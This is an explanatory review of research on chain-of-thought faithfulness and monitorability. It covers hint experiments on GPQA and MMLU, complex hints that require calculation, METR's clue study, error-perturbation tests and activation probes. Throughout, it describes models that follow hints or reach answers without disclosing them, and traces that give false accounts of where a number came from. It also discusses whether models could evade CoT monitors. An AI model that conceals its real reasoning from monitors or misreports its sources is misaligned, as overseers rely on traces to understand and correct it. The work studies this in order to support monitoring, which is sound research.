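A rough calculation suggests that the mix of correct and incorrect hints explains only part of the gap. Suppose R1's faithfulness is 34 points lower with correct hints than with incorrect ones, the median difference in the replication. For the mix to produce R1's whole fall of about 15 points, the share of correct hints among those it follows would have to be about 44 percentage points higher on GPQA than on MMLU. In Young's runs, R1 got 9.8% of MMLU questions and 18.5% of GPQA questions wrong. Suppose every question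 comes with an incorrect hint, every question R1 gets wrong also comes with a correct one, and R1 prefers correct hints equally strongly on both sets. The share of correct hints among those it follows would then be at most 16 points higher on GPQA, however strong that preference is. That would lower faithfulness by about 5 points, a third of the fall. The version of R1 that Chen and colleagues tested may have got more GPQA questions wrong, which would raise this limit. But models follow incorrect hints more often on GPQA, which would tend to reduce the share of correct ones.

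Models sometimes switch to the right answer by chance, which makes the comparison less certain. The correction for chance assumes that such switches are spread evenly over the options, but a capable model that misses a question and tries again is more likely to land on the right answer than on another wrong one. When the replication asked questions again without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% of its earlier misses right, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. If the second attempt had included a correct hint, those answers would have looked like followed hints, and a trace that truthfully described solving the problem would have counted as unfaithful. When the replication dropped every question that a model got right at least once in five attempts without a hint, the median difference between incorrect and correct hints shrank from 34 points to 19, but all thirty models still showed a difference.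 The 34-point difference in the calculation above already includes these switches, so they don't add to the 5 points unless they make up a larger share of the followed hints on GPQA.

The followed hints may also differ in how much they influenced the answer. On an easy question, a hint has to overturn an answer the model was fairly sure of, so the model may have to rely on it explicitly. On a hard question, the model may be undecided between two options, and a small influence is enough. In another trace from the replication, R1 went back and forth between two options on a question about the odd one out, then settled on the one the user favoured. It noted that the user thought so too, and the two judges disagreed about whether it had relied on the hint. If GPQA produces more cases like this, its traces could score lower because each hint had a smaller influence. This would be a real effect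 of difficulty, but leaving out small influences more often is less worrying than leaving out large ones. The published scores can't distinguish small influences from large ones because they count every switch equally.

Traces may also omit hints more often on hard questions because the model has more to write about and leaves some things out. To test whether omissions are partly due to chance, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces for each question and calculated the probability that at least one of several traces mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this probability reached almost 90% with 16 traces for one small Google model. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra traces made little difference. Some omissions are therefore due to chance, but others are systematic. The questions were fairly easy, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of omission becomes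 more common on GPQA.

All 12 models in Young's data answered the same 498 questions, so comparing them avoids the difference in subjects. Models that were more accurate without hints, and so presumably found the questions easier, also tended to acknowledge the hints more. Calculated from Young's published figures, the rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness is between 0.73 and 0.76 across the three labelling methods (1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly). It is 0.66 if the Sonnet judge's rates are calculated with equal weight for each hint type. This supports a link between faithfulness and how difficult the questions are for each model. But the more accurate models were also trained differently, which could have improved their accuracy and their reporting of hints separately.

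*Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this finding. Models acknowledged hints most often on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM-Hard and MATH-500, and the paper suggests that complex tasks may lead models to cite the hint as a justification. However, its rates are shares of all responses, including those in which the hint had no effect. Suppose a model follows the hint on 10 of 100 easy questions and acknowledges it on 5 of those, then follows it on 40 of 100 hard questions and acknowledges it on 12 of those. Acknowledgement rises from 5% to 12% of all responses but falls from 50% to 30% of followed hints. Both findings could therefore be true of the same model.

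All the hints that Chen and colleagues used give away the answer, so a model can follow them without reasoning, however hard the question is. Anthropic acknowledges that the tasks weren't difficult enough to require a trace, and that a model might have to reveal its reasoning on tasks that do. The difficulty of using the hint may matter more than the difficulty of the question. *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports that 11 models unfaithfully followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate, but followed hints that require calculation at close to that rate.

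## Hints that take calculation to use

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors*, argue that a trace can serve as a post-hoc rationalisation or as a computation. In a rationalisation, the model has already settled on its answer, so the trace doesn't have to include the real reason. In a computation, the model can't reach the answer in a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token). It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so part of the work must appear in the trace.

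Suppose the stray note about Maya's pens gave the answer as 17 × 5 − 46 instead of 39. A model that can't work this out in one pass has to write 85, or something equivalent, before it can use the note. A reader would then notice a number that has nothing to do with 4 boxes of 12 pens. By this argument, difficulty should make traces more revealing, which seems to contradict the finding that models acknowledge hints less often on GPQA.

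### Why a model might have to write things down

The argument rests on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but not the reverse. The model can return a late result to an early layer only by writing it as a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass. A long enough chain of steps in which each step needs the previous result therefore has to go through the text.

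Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count the operations in the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can carry out between one written token and the next. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the chain has at most 11,662 operations. Doubling the length of the text the model reads adds only 20 to that maximum.

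Researchers can't tell from a limit in the thousands of operations whether a particular hint is too hard for a model to use silently. Adding two small numbers takes far fewer operations, so a model that can't do it in one pass probably hasn't learned to, even though its architecture would allow it. Researchers therefore have to test each model on each kind of hint.

Korbak and colleagues note that even when a model has to write down some of its reasoning, other relevant reasoning can stay hidden, and the model could in principle use words in ways people don't understand. They still expect people to understand most traces, because models learn how to use words from human text.

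### Simple and complex hints on GPQA

Emmons and colleagues gave Gemini models GPQA questions in three conditions, which Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) describe in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*:

- No hint.
- A simple hint, which states a wrong answer in metadata around the question.
- A complex hint, which gives a rule that the model must calculate to get the wrong answer.

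The baseline is how often the model picks that wrong option in the first condition. The models followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate and often didn't mention them. They followed complex hints at close to the baseline rate, and when they did follow one, they often wrote out the calculation. After reading the traces, Emmons and colleagues judged that the models couldn't reliably decode the complex hints without writing out the calculation.

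*Evaluating CoT Faithfulness*, by the Harvard students Chen, Crosier Samuel and Weninger, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 19% of the time when hints were simple. The students repeated the experiment on GPT-5 mini with 450 GPQA questions. GPT-5 mini followed 33% of simple hints and 15% of complex ones without mentioning them, against a baseline of about 8%, according to their figures. It mentioned and followed complex hints in about 5% of responses. The undisclosed rate was therefore lower for complex hints mainly because the model followed them less often, not because it mentioned them much more often.

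Those percentages leave out responses that came with no trace. Including them raises the figure for simple hints from 33% to 73%. OpenAI shows users only a summary of this model's reasoning, and sometimes not even that, so a missing trace doesn't mean the model wrote no reasoning.

### The replication on eleven models

Dhoot, Hao and Roe extended the comparison to eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Dhoot had published the main results earlier, as *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. Each model received 60 GPQA questions, drawn at random from those it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. This filter reduces how often a model picks the hinted option because it doesn't know the answer. It roughly halved the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints and barely changed the rate for simple ones.

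The main measure is the rate of undisclosed following minus the no-hint baseline. For simple hints, it ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was at most 0.05 (three questions in sixty) for ten of the eleven models. The other model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, reached 0.17, which was still well below its figure for simple hints. Its complex hints were of a different type, with a calculation followed by a lookup.

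The contrast is less informative for some models. GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron 3 and AI2's OLMo 3 showed little or no difference between the two kinds of hint. The first two, at least, rarely followed simple hints without disclosing it, so there was little undisclosed use to reduce. Claude Opus 4.8 most clearly fits Emmons and colleagues' prediction, because it still followed complex hints often and almost always disclosed doing so.

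For simple hints, the judge model checked whether the trace referred to the supplied answer or relied on it. For complex hints, it checked whether the trace carried out the calculation. A trace that included the calculation but not its source would therefore count as disclosing a complex hint, while one that mentioned the metadata but gave only a letter would not. This difference in standards could explain some of the difference in disclosure, but not why most models followed complex hints less often.

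### How much a model needs its trace

Dhoot and colleagues also measured how far each model needs a trace to decode a hint:

need = accuracy at decoding the hint with a trace − accuracy when the model must answer at once

Need here refers to decoding the hint, not answering the GPQA question. It differs from dependence, which researchers test by altering the steps of a particular trace. A model that decodes every hint with a trace has a need of 0.75 if it decodes 25% of them without one, and 0.05 if it decodes 95%.

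One of the easiest hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and says that the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, where "mod 4" means the remainder after division by 4. To decode it, a model has to:

1. Convert the letters to numbers: X = 23 and D = 3.
2. Add them: 23 + 3 = 26.
3. Take the remainder: 26 = 6 × 4 + 2, so the remainder is 2.
4. Convert back to a letter: 2 is C.

If a model can do the whole calculation in one pass, it could choose C and write a trace about chemistry. Otherwise, it has to write down some of the intermediate results or ignore the hint.

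Dhoot and colleagues used five types of hint: letter sums like this one, products of large numbers, repeated calculations, puzzles solved by eliminating options, and sums that give a position in a second list. With a trace, nearly every model decoded nearly every hint, so differences in need come almost entirely from how well the models decode hints without one. For products of large numbers, need was at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5, and most of the other models also needed a trace. Most models could solve the elimination puzzles without writing a trace, but GPT-OSS-120B could not.

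Each type of hint came in three levels of difficulty, and the need for a trace did not rise steadily from one level to the next. Without a trace, OLMo 3's accuracy on the elimination puzzles fell from 83% to 28% and then 4%, but most models did about equally well at all three levels of a given type. One reason may be that longer hints aren't always harder. For example, the remainder of a product after division by 4 depends only on the last two digits of each number. For 4657 × 3286, 57 leaves a remainder of 1 and 86 leaves 2, so the product leaves 2. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B don't seem to use this shortcut, since they became less accurate as the numbers grew.

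Dhoot and colleagues found no relationship between how much a model needed to write out the steps and how often it followed a hint without disclosing it, so need does not seem to be the whole explanation for disclosure. Undisclosed following was at most 0.30 for every pairing of a model with a type of complex hint, including where the model could have decoded the hint silently. The researchers suggest that training may have made writing out the steps a habit.

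### Clues that models have to use

Most models rarely follow complex hints, so there are few cases in which to check what they disclose. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the research organisation METR avoided this problem by pushing models to use its hints. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B with 131 hints, ranging from plainly stated answers to brainteasers. One hint, disguised as a note on a software change, gives the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

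The questions were hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are difficult to guess. METR kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. To estimate whether a model needed a reasoning trace to decode a clue, METR asked it to decode the clue immediately. A clue counted as trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and as requiring a trace if it succeeded at most 1% of the time.

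Without special prompting, the models often worked on the mathematics problem and ignored the clue, so METR wrote a prompt that labelled the problem unsolvable and the clue solvable. METR kept only the clues that the Claude models used at least 95% of the time, and set a lower threshold for Qwen.

METR judged the traces by two standards. The strict one requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepts a trace that shows every major step of working the clue out. The models weren't reliably faithful by the strict standard, even on complex clues. By the relaxed standard, only 3 of 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace were plausibly unfaithful. Some of those runs used prompts designed to discourage disclosure, which should have made failures more common. But the runs are far from independent, because they reuse about 55 clues, many built from similar templates.

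In one unfaithful run, the clue was the length of the same Latin phrase plus 59. The model wrote about the mathematics problem without writing out a count of the characters, yet gave the correct answer, 113. A model that fails when it must answer immediately may therefore still succeed during a long trace without writing down the calculation. METR points out that 1,000 tokens give the model 1,000 forward passes, so the test for need can overstate how much of the calculation it has to write out.

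The two standards differ on traces that show the calculation but misreport its source. METR gives the invented example of a clue that reads "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. This trace passes the relaxed standard, but it is unfaithful because, like the backwards trace for Maya's pens, it gives a false account of where a number came from. If the model needs the trace to do a calculation, the calculation has to appear in the text, but the stated reason for doing it can still be false.

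The prompt is also a weakness, because a model told to solve the clue isn't cheating when it does so and has little to conceal. METR acknowledges that the prompt may have made models mention clues unusually often. But faithfulness on easy clues was low with the same prompt, even by the relaxed standard, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference between easy and complex clues.

### A hard question with an easy hint

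Chen and colleagues made the questions harder but left the hints as easy to copy, so the extra difficulty didn't force the model to write anything about the hint in its trace. Emmons and colleagues kept the questions the same and made the hints harder to use. Traces can therefore become less faithful as questions get harder, but more revealing as hints get harder to use.

The later studies found the effect of harder hints both on questions that models can usually answer and on questions that they can't:

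| Questions | Hint states the answer | Hint takes calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually answered correctly (Dhoot and colleagues) | Undisclosed following 0.03 to 0.38 above baseline | At most 0.05 above baseline in ten of eleven models |
| Never answered correctly in ten attempts (METR) | Often unfaithful, even by the relaxed standard | 3 of 21,272 runs plausibly unfaithful by the relaxed standard |

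The two rows use different measures, so they don't show whether question difficulty matters when the hint stays the same. Dhoot and colleagues' filter also means that their GPQA questions weren't especially hard for the models that answered them, even though GPQA is known as a difficult benchmark.

Without a hint, the hard part is the question itself, so if the argument from need is right, a model will write out much of its solution. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a judge model score traces that led to correct answers on GPQA and other difficult sets. Five reasoning models averaged between 95% and 99% for completeness, meaning that a reader could reach the answer from the text without filling in important steps. These scores fit the prediction, but they don't test faithfulness, because the afterthought trace for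 Maya's pens would also get full marks even though the model had finished the sum before writing it down.

### Forced and chosen disclosure

A model may not use a complex hint because it can't decode it, or because having to reason about the hint openly makes the model less likely to act on it. Dhoot and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations. Nearly all their models could decode the hints when asked to do so with a trace, so the only ability they could lack is decoding them silently. But a model that could decode a hint silently and didn't use it would produce the same low rate. The low rates for complex hints therefore don't prove that models can't follow such hints in secret.

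Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to think out loud (necessity) and its tendency to do so (propensity). If a model would otherwise leave a hint out of its reasoning, only necessity gives a reason to expect the model to disclose it. A model that could have decoded the hint silently but wrote out the steps anyway did so out of propensity, which further training could change.

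There is some evidence that training changes what models disclose. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo 3 at successive stages of training, using simple hints that never require a trace. After correction for chance, the model failed to disclose 43% of the hints it followed after the stage in which it imitated example responses, and 57% after the next stage, which trained it on preferences between responses. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter traces. On GPQA Diamond, a judge's average score for how complete and readable its traces were fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

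Models' need to write out long calculations could also weaken if they become able to do more computation between one written token and the next. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that this capacity has grown slowly in models with public weights, mostly in line with their number of layers. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The capacity could increase sharply in designs that feed a model's internal state directly into its next pass, because a long calculation would no longer have to go through words.

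## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

The hint experiments suggest that models write out calculations they can't do silently, but those experiments don't test whether the answer depends on the written steps. Lanham and colleagues had earlier tested this by shortening and altering traces. Jia and Mu later altered steps on questions of varying difficulty, and Boppana and colleagues measured how early in a trace they could predict the final answer. Both later studies concluded that the written steps matter more on harder questions.

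### Altering one step

Jia and Mu start with a question the model has answered correctly in at least three written steps. They alter one step, delete everything after it, and make the model continue from there. They prefer this to showing the model the altered trace and asking for an answer in a new turn, because the model could then solve the problem from the beginning.

In one of their examples, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the trace gives a total of 8. They change the 3 to a 7 and the total to 12. The model can then do one of three things:

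- Ignore the error: it continues as if the step had been right and answers 8.
- Correct the error: it points out that the problem said 3, not 7, and answers 8.
- Follow the error: it answers 12.

For GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or swapped an operator, such as a plus for a minus. For MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they inserted a false claim in words, such as a confident statement that a wrong option is right or a reason to rule out the correct one. They placed the errors a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the trace. Gemma-2-9B produced 21,238 continuations that they could label.

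The line between ignoring and correcting an error is blurred. When a judge model sorted the continuations that didn't follow the error, it labelled between 4% and 89% of them as ignoring it, depending on which of four sets of instructions it had. The share that followed the error is more stable, because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong:

| Model | Measure | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
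|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Original accuracy | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Errors followed | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original accuracy | 55.3% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Errors followed | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1 distillation, 7B | Original accuracy | 38.5% | 52.4% | 20.2% |
| R1 distillation, 7B | Errors followed | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed errors more often on the sets it found harder. The same pattern appears across subjects within MMLU, where all the questions have four options and the researchers used the same kinds of error. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology (93% accuracy), 35.2% in high-school physics (67% accuracy) and 52.2% in college mathematics (36% accuracy). The highest rate was 53.7%, in global facts, but that figure comes from only 54 continuations.

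### Is it the difficulty or the kind of error?

In the original experiment, GSM8K was the only set with numerical errors, so Gemma might have ignored them because numerical errors are easy to ignore. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of error on GSM8K and on a harder set, the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard:

| Kind of error | Followed on GSM8K | Followed on multistep arithmetic |
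|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Gemma followed both kinds of error more often on the harder problems. The rise from 3.9% to 64.5% is slightly exaggerated, because the GSM8K figure includes swapped operators, which Gemma followed only 2.6% of the time. For altered numbers alone, the GSM8K rate was 8.6%, which still leaves a gap of 56 percentage points. The size of the error made little difference. When the researchers added only 1 to a number, Gemma followed the error 6.1% of the time on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic.

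Whether a model follows an error also depends on the kind of error. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed numerical errors 46 percentage points more often than false claims in words. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, true-or-false logic and object counting, it followed only 18.9% and 16.2% of numerical errors. Jia and Mu suggest that a changed number damages the calculation in arithmetic tasks but is irrelevant noise in others.

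They also report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of explained deviance and the kind of error for 0.8%. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model's predictions fit the outcomes, and explained deviance is how much it falls when the model includes difficulty, the kind of error, and the interaction between the two. Together, these factors reduce the deviance by about 3,610, of which difficulty accounts for 3,567.

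The 98.8% is therefore a share of the variation that the three factors explain, not of all the variation in whether Gemma follows an error. The paper doesn't give the total deviance, but a rough calculation from its published rates gives about 32,000, of which difficulty would explain about 11%.

Even the comparison between difficulty and kind of error is uncertain. The regression measures difficulty by ranking four groups of questions, which also differ in subject and format. The hardest group, multistep arithmetic, contains only numerical errors in this analysis, so the regression can't fully separate the two factors. Some of the high rate that it attributes to difficulty in that group may be due to the kind of error.

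### Llama and a distilled reasoning model

Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed errors more often. It followed numerical errors about 12% of the time on GSM8K and about 78% of the time on multistep arithmetic. Its accuracy was almost the same on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and so was the rate at which it followed errors. These results fit the idea that how often a model follows errors depends on how hard the problem is for that model.

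The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a small model trained on R1's output. It followed far fewer errors than the other two, and fewer on MMLU than on GSM8K. This order would be expected if difficulty is relative to the model, although Jia and Mu describe it as an exception to the pattern. The model followed the fewest errors on the set where it was most accurate and the most where it was least accurate. But the gap between MMLU and GSM8K is small, and the researchers kept only responses with at least four steps, which changed the mix of questions.

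They suggest that reasoning training made the model better at checking its work. The placement of the errors could also explain the low rates. A model of this type writes a long block of thinking and then a shorter solution for the user, and the researchers altered steps in the shorter solution. If the thinking was still in the model's context, the model could have found the right answer there. The low rates may therefore be weak evidence about whether the answer depended on the thinking.

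### What following an error can show

Some of the apparent errors in the BIG-Bench Hard results were scoring mistakes, because the program that read the final answers misread some correct ones that were words or option letters. Two people relabelled 500 of Gemma's continuations, including a random sample of 60. In that sample, they found that Gemma had followed the error in 6 of the 25 continuations from BIG-Bench Hard (24%), compared with 11 (44%) under the original labels.

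The annotators also checked 35 continuations from BIG-Bench Hard that the program had labelled as following an error, and confirmed 21 (60%). If this holds for the whole set, the true rate is about 25% instead of 40.9%, barely above the 22.3% for MMLU. The highest rates within BIG-Bench Hard are particularly doubtful because they come from questions with the kind of answers that the program misread. Gemma appeared to follow 96.8% of errors in questions about geometric shapes and 87.1% in questions about formal fallacies. Multistep arithmetic has whole-number answers, which are easier to score. Jia and Mu regard the differences between MMLU subjects as their cleanest evidence.

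Lucky guesses may also explain part of those differences. The researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, 7,691 of 11,390 in Gemma's case, and some of those answers may have been guesses. Suppose that, on each four-option question, Gemma either reliably gives the right answer or picks at random. Guesses would then make up about 3% of its correct answers in high-school psychology but 59% in college mathematics. A guessed answer could easily change after any change to the trace, even if the model doesn't use the altered step. This could raise the rate in hard subjects, where more of the original answers may have been guesses.

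Continuing from unaltered steps could serve as a control and help to measure this, but Jia and Mu report no such continuations. This control might not reveal much in their set-up, because the model always picked its most likely next token, so an unaltered trace should lead to the same answer again. Rewording a step without changing its meaning, or sampling several continuations from each version, would be more informative. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace isn't enough to judge a step's influence and recommend resampling the text that follows the step.

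Jia and Mu offer some evidence that the altered steps caused the wrong answers. They measured what share of the tokens introduced by the altered step reappeared in the continuation. On MMLU, the share was 3.8% when Gemma followed the error and 1.9% when it ignored the error. The difference is in the expected direction, but it can't show how many of the wrong answers the altered step caused.

A more basic problem is that the test measures a model's ability to recover from an error as well as its dependence on the text. Suppose a model uses the written 48 when it solves the problem about Maya's pens. If someone changes the 48 to 58, the model may notice that 4 × 12 isn't 58 and use the right number. The test would count this as ignoring or correcting the error, even though the original answer depended on the 48. On a harder multiplication, the same model might not notice the mistake, so the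 rate of following errors would rise with difficulty even if the model depended on its text equally in both cases.

A model following an error is reasonable evidence that the text can change its answer, but the text may still have mattered when the model doesn't follow the error. Jia and Mu call traces on easy problems "decorative", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. They argue that the similar results for small and large errors rule out a simple lack of competence. But a number that is off by 1 may be just as hard to notice as one that is off by more, so this comparison doesn't separate dependence on the text from the ability to recover from errors.

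Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found the opposite pattern for difficulty. They had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and let the original model finish. They compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy of normal solutions:

| Model | Accuracy kept on GSM8K | Accuracy kept on MATH-500 |
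|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 13% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 44% | 63% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 70% | 72% |
| R1 | 93% | 98% |

These percentages are calculated from the published accuracies. MATH-500 has competition problems that are harder than those in GSM8K, yet all seven models, including two smaller ones not in the table, kept a larger share of their accuracy on it. One possible reason is that 100 tokens cover much of a short GSM8K solution but may cover only the start of a longer MATH-500 solution, which leaves the model more room to recover.

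The two studies also differ on how often models recover from errors on GSM8K. Jia and Mu's Gemma-2-9B reached the right answer despite about 96% of the errors, while the larger Gemma in Silver and colleagues' experiment kept only 13% of its accuracy. Silver and colleagues' errors sometimes changed the meaning of a phrase, for example from 60% of an amount to 60% more than it, whereas most of Jia and Mu's GSM8K errors were swapped operators. A swapped operator may do little damage if the correct result is still written next to it. The rate at which a model follows errors therefore depends heavily on how researchers write them, so it doesn't measure the share of answers that depend on the trace.

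### Predicting the answer partway through

Boppana and colleagues left the steps unaltered and asked how early the model's final answer becomes predictable. They used DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, whose activations are open to researchers, on GPQA Diamond and a corrected version of MMLU. At successive points in each trace, they compared three ways of predicting the answer the model would eventually give:

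- A probe reads the model's activations up to that point and gives a probability for each of the four options.
- Forced answering ends the thinking there, starts the answer for the model, and checks which option it considers most likely.
- A reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the text so far and says which option the model seems to favour, if any.

If the probe or forced answering can predict the answer much earlier than the reader can, the model may have reached an answer without revealing it in the text. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. Some of the reader's delay comes from the study's design, because they told the reader not to solve the question and to predict an answer only if the text showed a clear preference.

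On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the reader caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The researchers summarised this by comparing how quickly the accuracies rose. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over a trace while the reader's rises from 20% to 100%. The probe gains 20 points and the reader 80, so the difference is 0.6. These are the reported scores:

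| Model | Methods compared | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Probe and reader | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| R1 | Forced answering and reader | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Probe and reader | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Forced answering and reader | 0.334 | 0.185 |

A score near zero means the two methods improve at the same rate, but one can still be more accurate than the other. On GPQA Diamond, the probe and forced answering remained more accurate than the reader. The contrast between the question sets is also much weaker for GPT-OSS than for R1. GPT-OSS's GPQA scores are about half its MMLU scores, while R1's GPQA scores are close to zero.

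Two of R1's MMLU traces illustrate the difference. In the first, the question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's eventual answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In the second, the question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe initially predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after R1 had gone through each option. At step 38, R1 brought up the difference between the two versions and switched its answer, and the probe's prediction also switched.

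Both examples come from the easier set, so a trace can affect the answer even on easier questions. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. R1 changed direction or expressed doubt less than half as often per step in those traces as in the others, which suggests that its expressions of doubt are usually somewhat related to real uncertainty. However, the researchers found no reliable pattern in whether the probe's prediction shifted before or after R1 expressed doubt.

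Comparing models on MMLU alone avoids the difference in question type between MMLU and GPQA. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models distilled from R1 and found that their answers became predictable later in the trace. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. Because the questions were the same, this is evidence that a question's difficulty for a particular model affects when its answer becomes predictable. The evidence is limited by the probes, which worked at only some layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, possibly because probe training was unstable.

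The researchers also used the probe to stop R1 early, taking the probe's prediction as the answer once its confidence passed a threshold. They report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond with similar accuracy. The gap is narrower in their detailed results, where a 95% threshold saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and an 80% threshold saved 50% on GPQA Diamond, each keeping 97% of the original accuracy. Because the thresholds differ, these savings don't directly measure how much more of the trace R1 needs on hard questions, but they suggest that much of the text is unnecessary for reaching an answer, even on GPQA Diamond.

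### What a probe can and can't show

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about its eventual answer, but the model may not have settled on that answer yet. In the Python example, the probe predicted, with 90% confidence, an answer that R1 later rejected. If the researchers had stopped the trace there, they would have got the wrong answer and might have concluded that the rest of the text was unnecessary.

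The probe could also learn to solve some questions itself instead of reading the model's answer. Boppana and colleagues checked for this by training a second probe on random labels, but the check doesn't rule it out because no probe could predict random labels on new questions. The second probe's accuracy was 28%, close to chance, compared with 88% for the real probe. A simpler probe that reads one token at a time reached only 32%, so the result depends on combining information from many tokens. Forced answering is better evidence because the model has to produce the answer itself, and it gave similar results for R1.

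Forced answering shows what the model would answer if it had to stop, which may be only its best guess so far. An abrupt stop can also put the model in a situation it rarely encountered in training, which can hide an answer it has already reached. For the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answering became less accurate in the second half of the trace, even though the models were closer to giving their final answer.

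Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jia and Mu trained probes that predicted with up to 86% accuracy whether Gemma would follow an error. They then pushed Gemma's activations along the direction one of these probes identified. This should have changed Gemma's behaviour if that direction controlled it, but it had no clear effect at any strength they tried. Using eight directions together changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where Gemma had followed an error, and only at the strongest setting.

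Finally, a probe can't show whether text written after an early answer is accurate, as it is in the afterthought trace for Maya's pens.

### When the answer settles on harder problems

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that the model matters more than the task. They forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning traces from three models on two competition mathematics sets, a logic puzzle set and GPQA Diamond. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence instead of rising gradually. For GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

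A Gemma 4 model's answer often stabilised after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the question set, while GPT-OSS 20B's stabilised after 43% to 68%. The two models differed more from each other than either did across tasks. Much of the trace came after the answer had stabilised, even on difficult mathematics.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the contrast between MMLU and GPQA. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces if the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the kind of easy question on which R1's answer was available from the beginning. Their result therefore covers only differences among problems where the trace helped. Difficulty may determine whether a model needs a trace at all, while the model's habits may determine how long it continues after finding an answer. Scalena and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS 20B's traces on MATH-500 were more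 than twice as long when the model considered another answer first, and suggest that complex tasks may involve more of this useful reasoning.

They then altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the jump and removed the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers only after the jump, it kept its answer in 95%. Unlike Jia and Mu, they also tested the part up to the jump without altering it, and the model always gave its original answer. This makes it much more likely that the altered numbers caused the model to change its answers.

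The comparison between the two parts is less even, because the model could still read the intact earlier part when Scalena and colleagues altered the later one. When they altered the earlier part, the model had no intact version to use. This could explain some of the difference between 61% and 95%. Scalena and colleagues also caution that text after the jump may do things that forced answering doesn't detect, such as helping the model calibrate its confidence.

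Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, add some evidence on difficulty from nine models and seven question sets. At each step, they used the model's activations to estimate how strongly it favoured the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% were steps where the model kept writing but the estimate barely changed.

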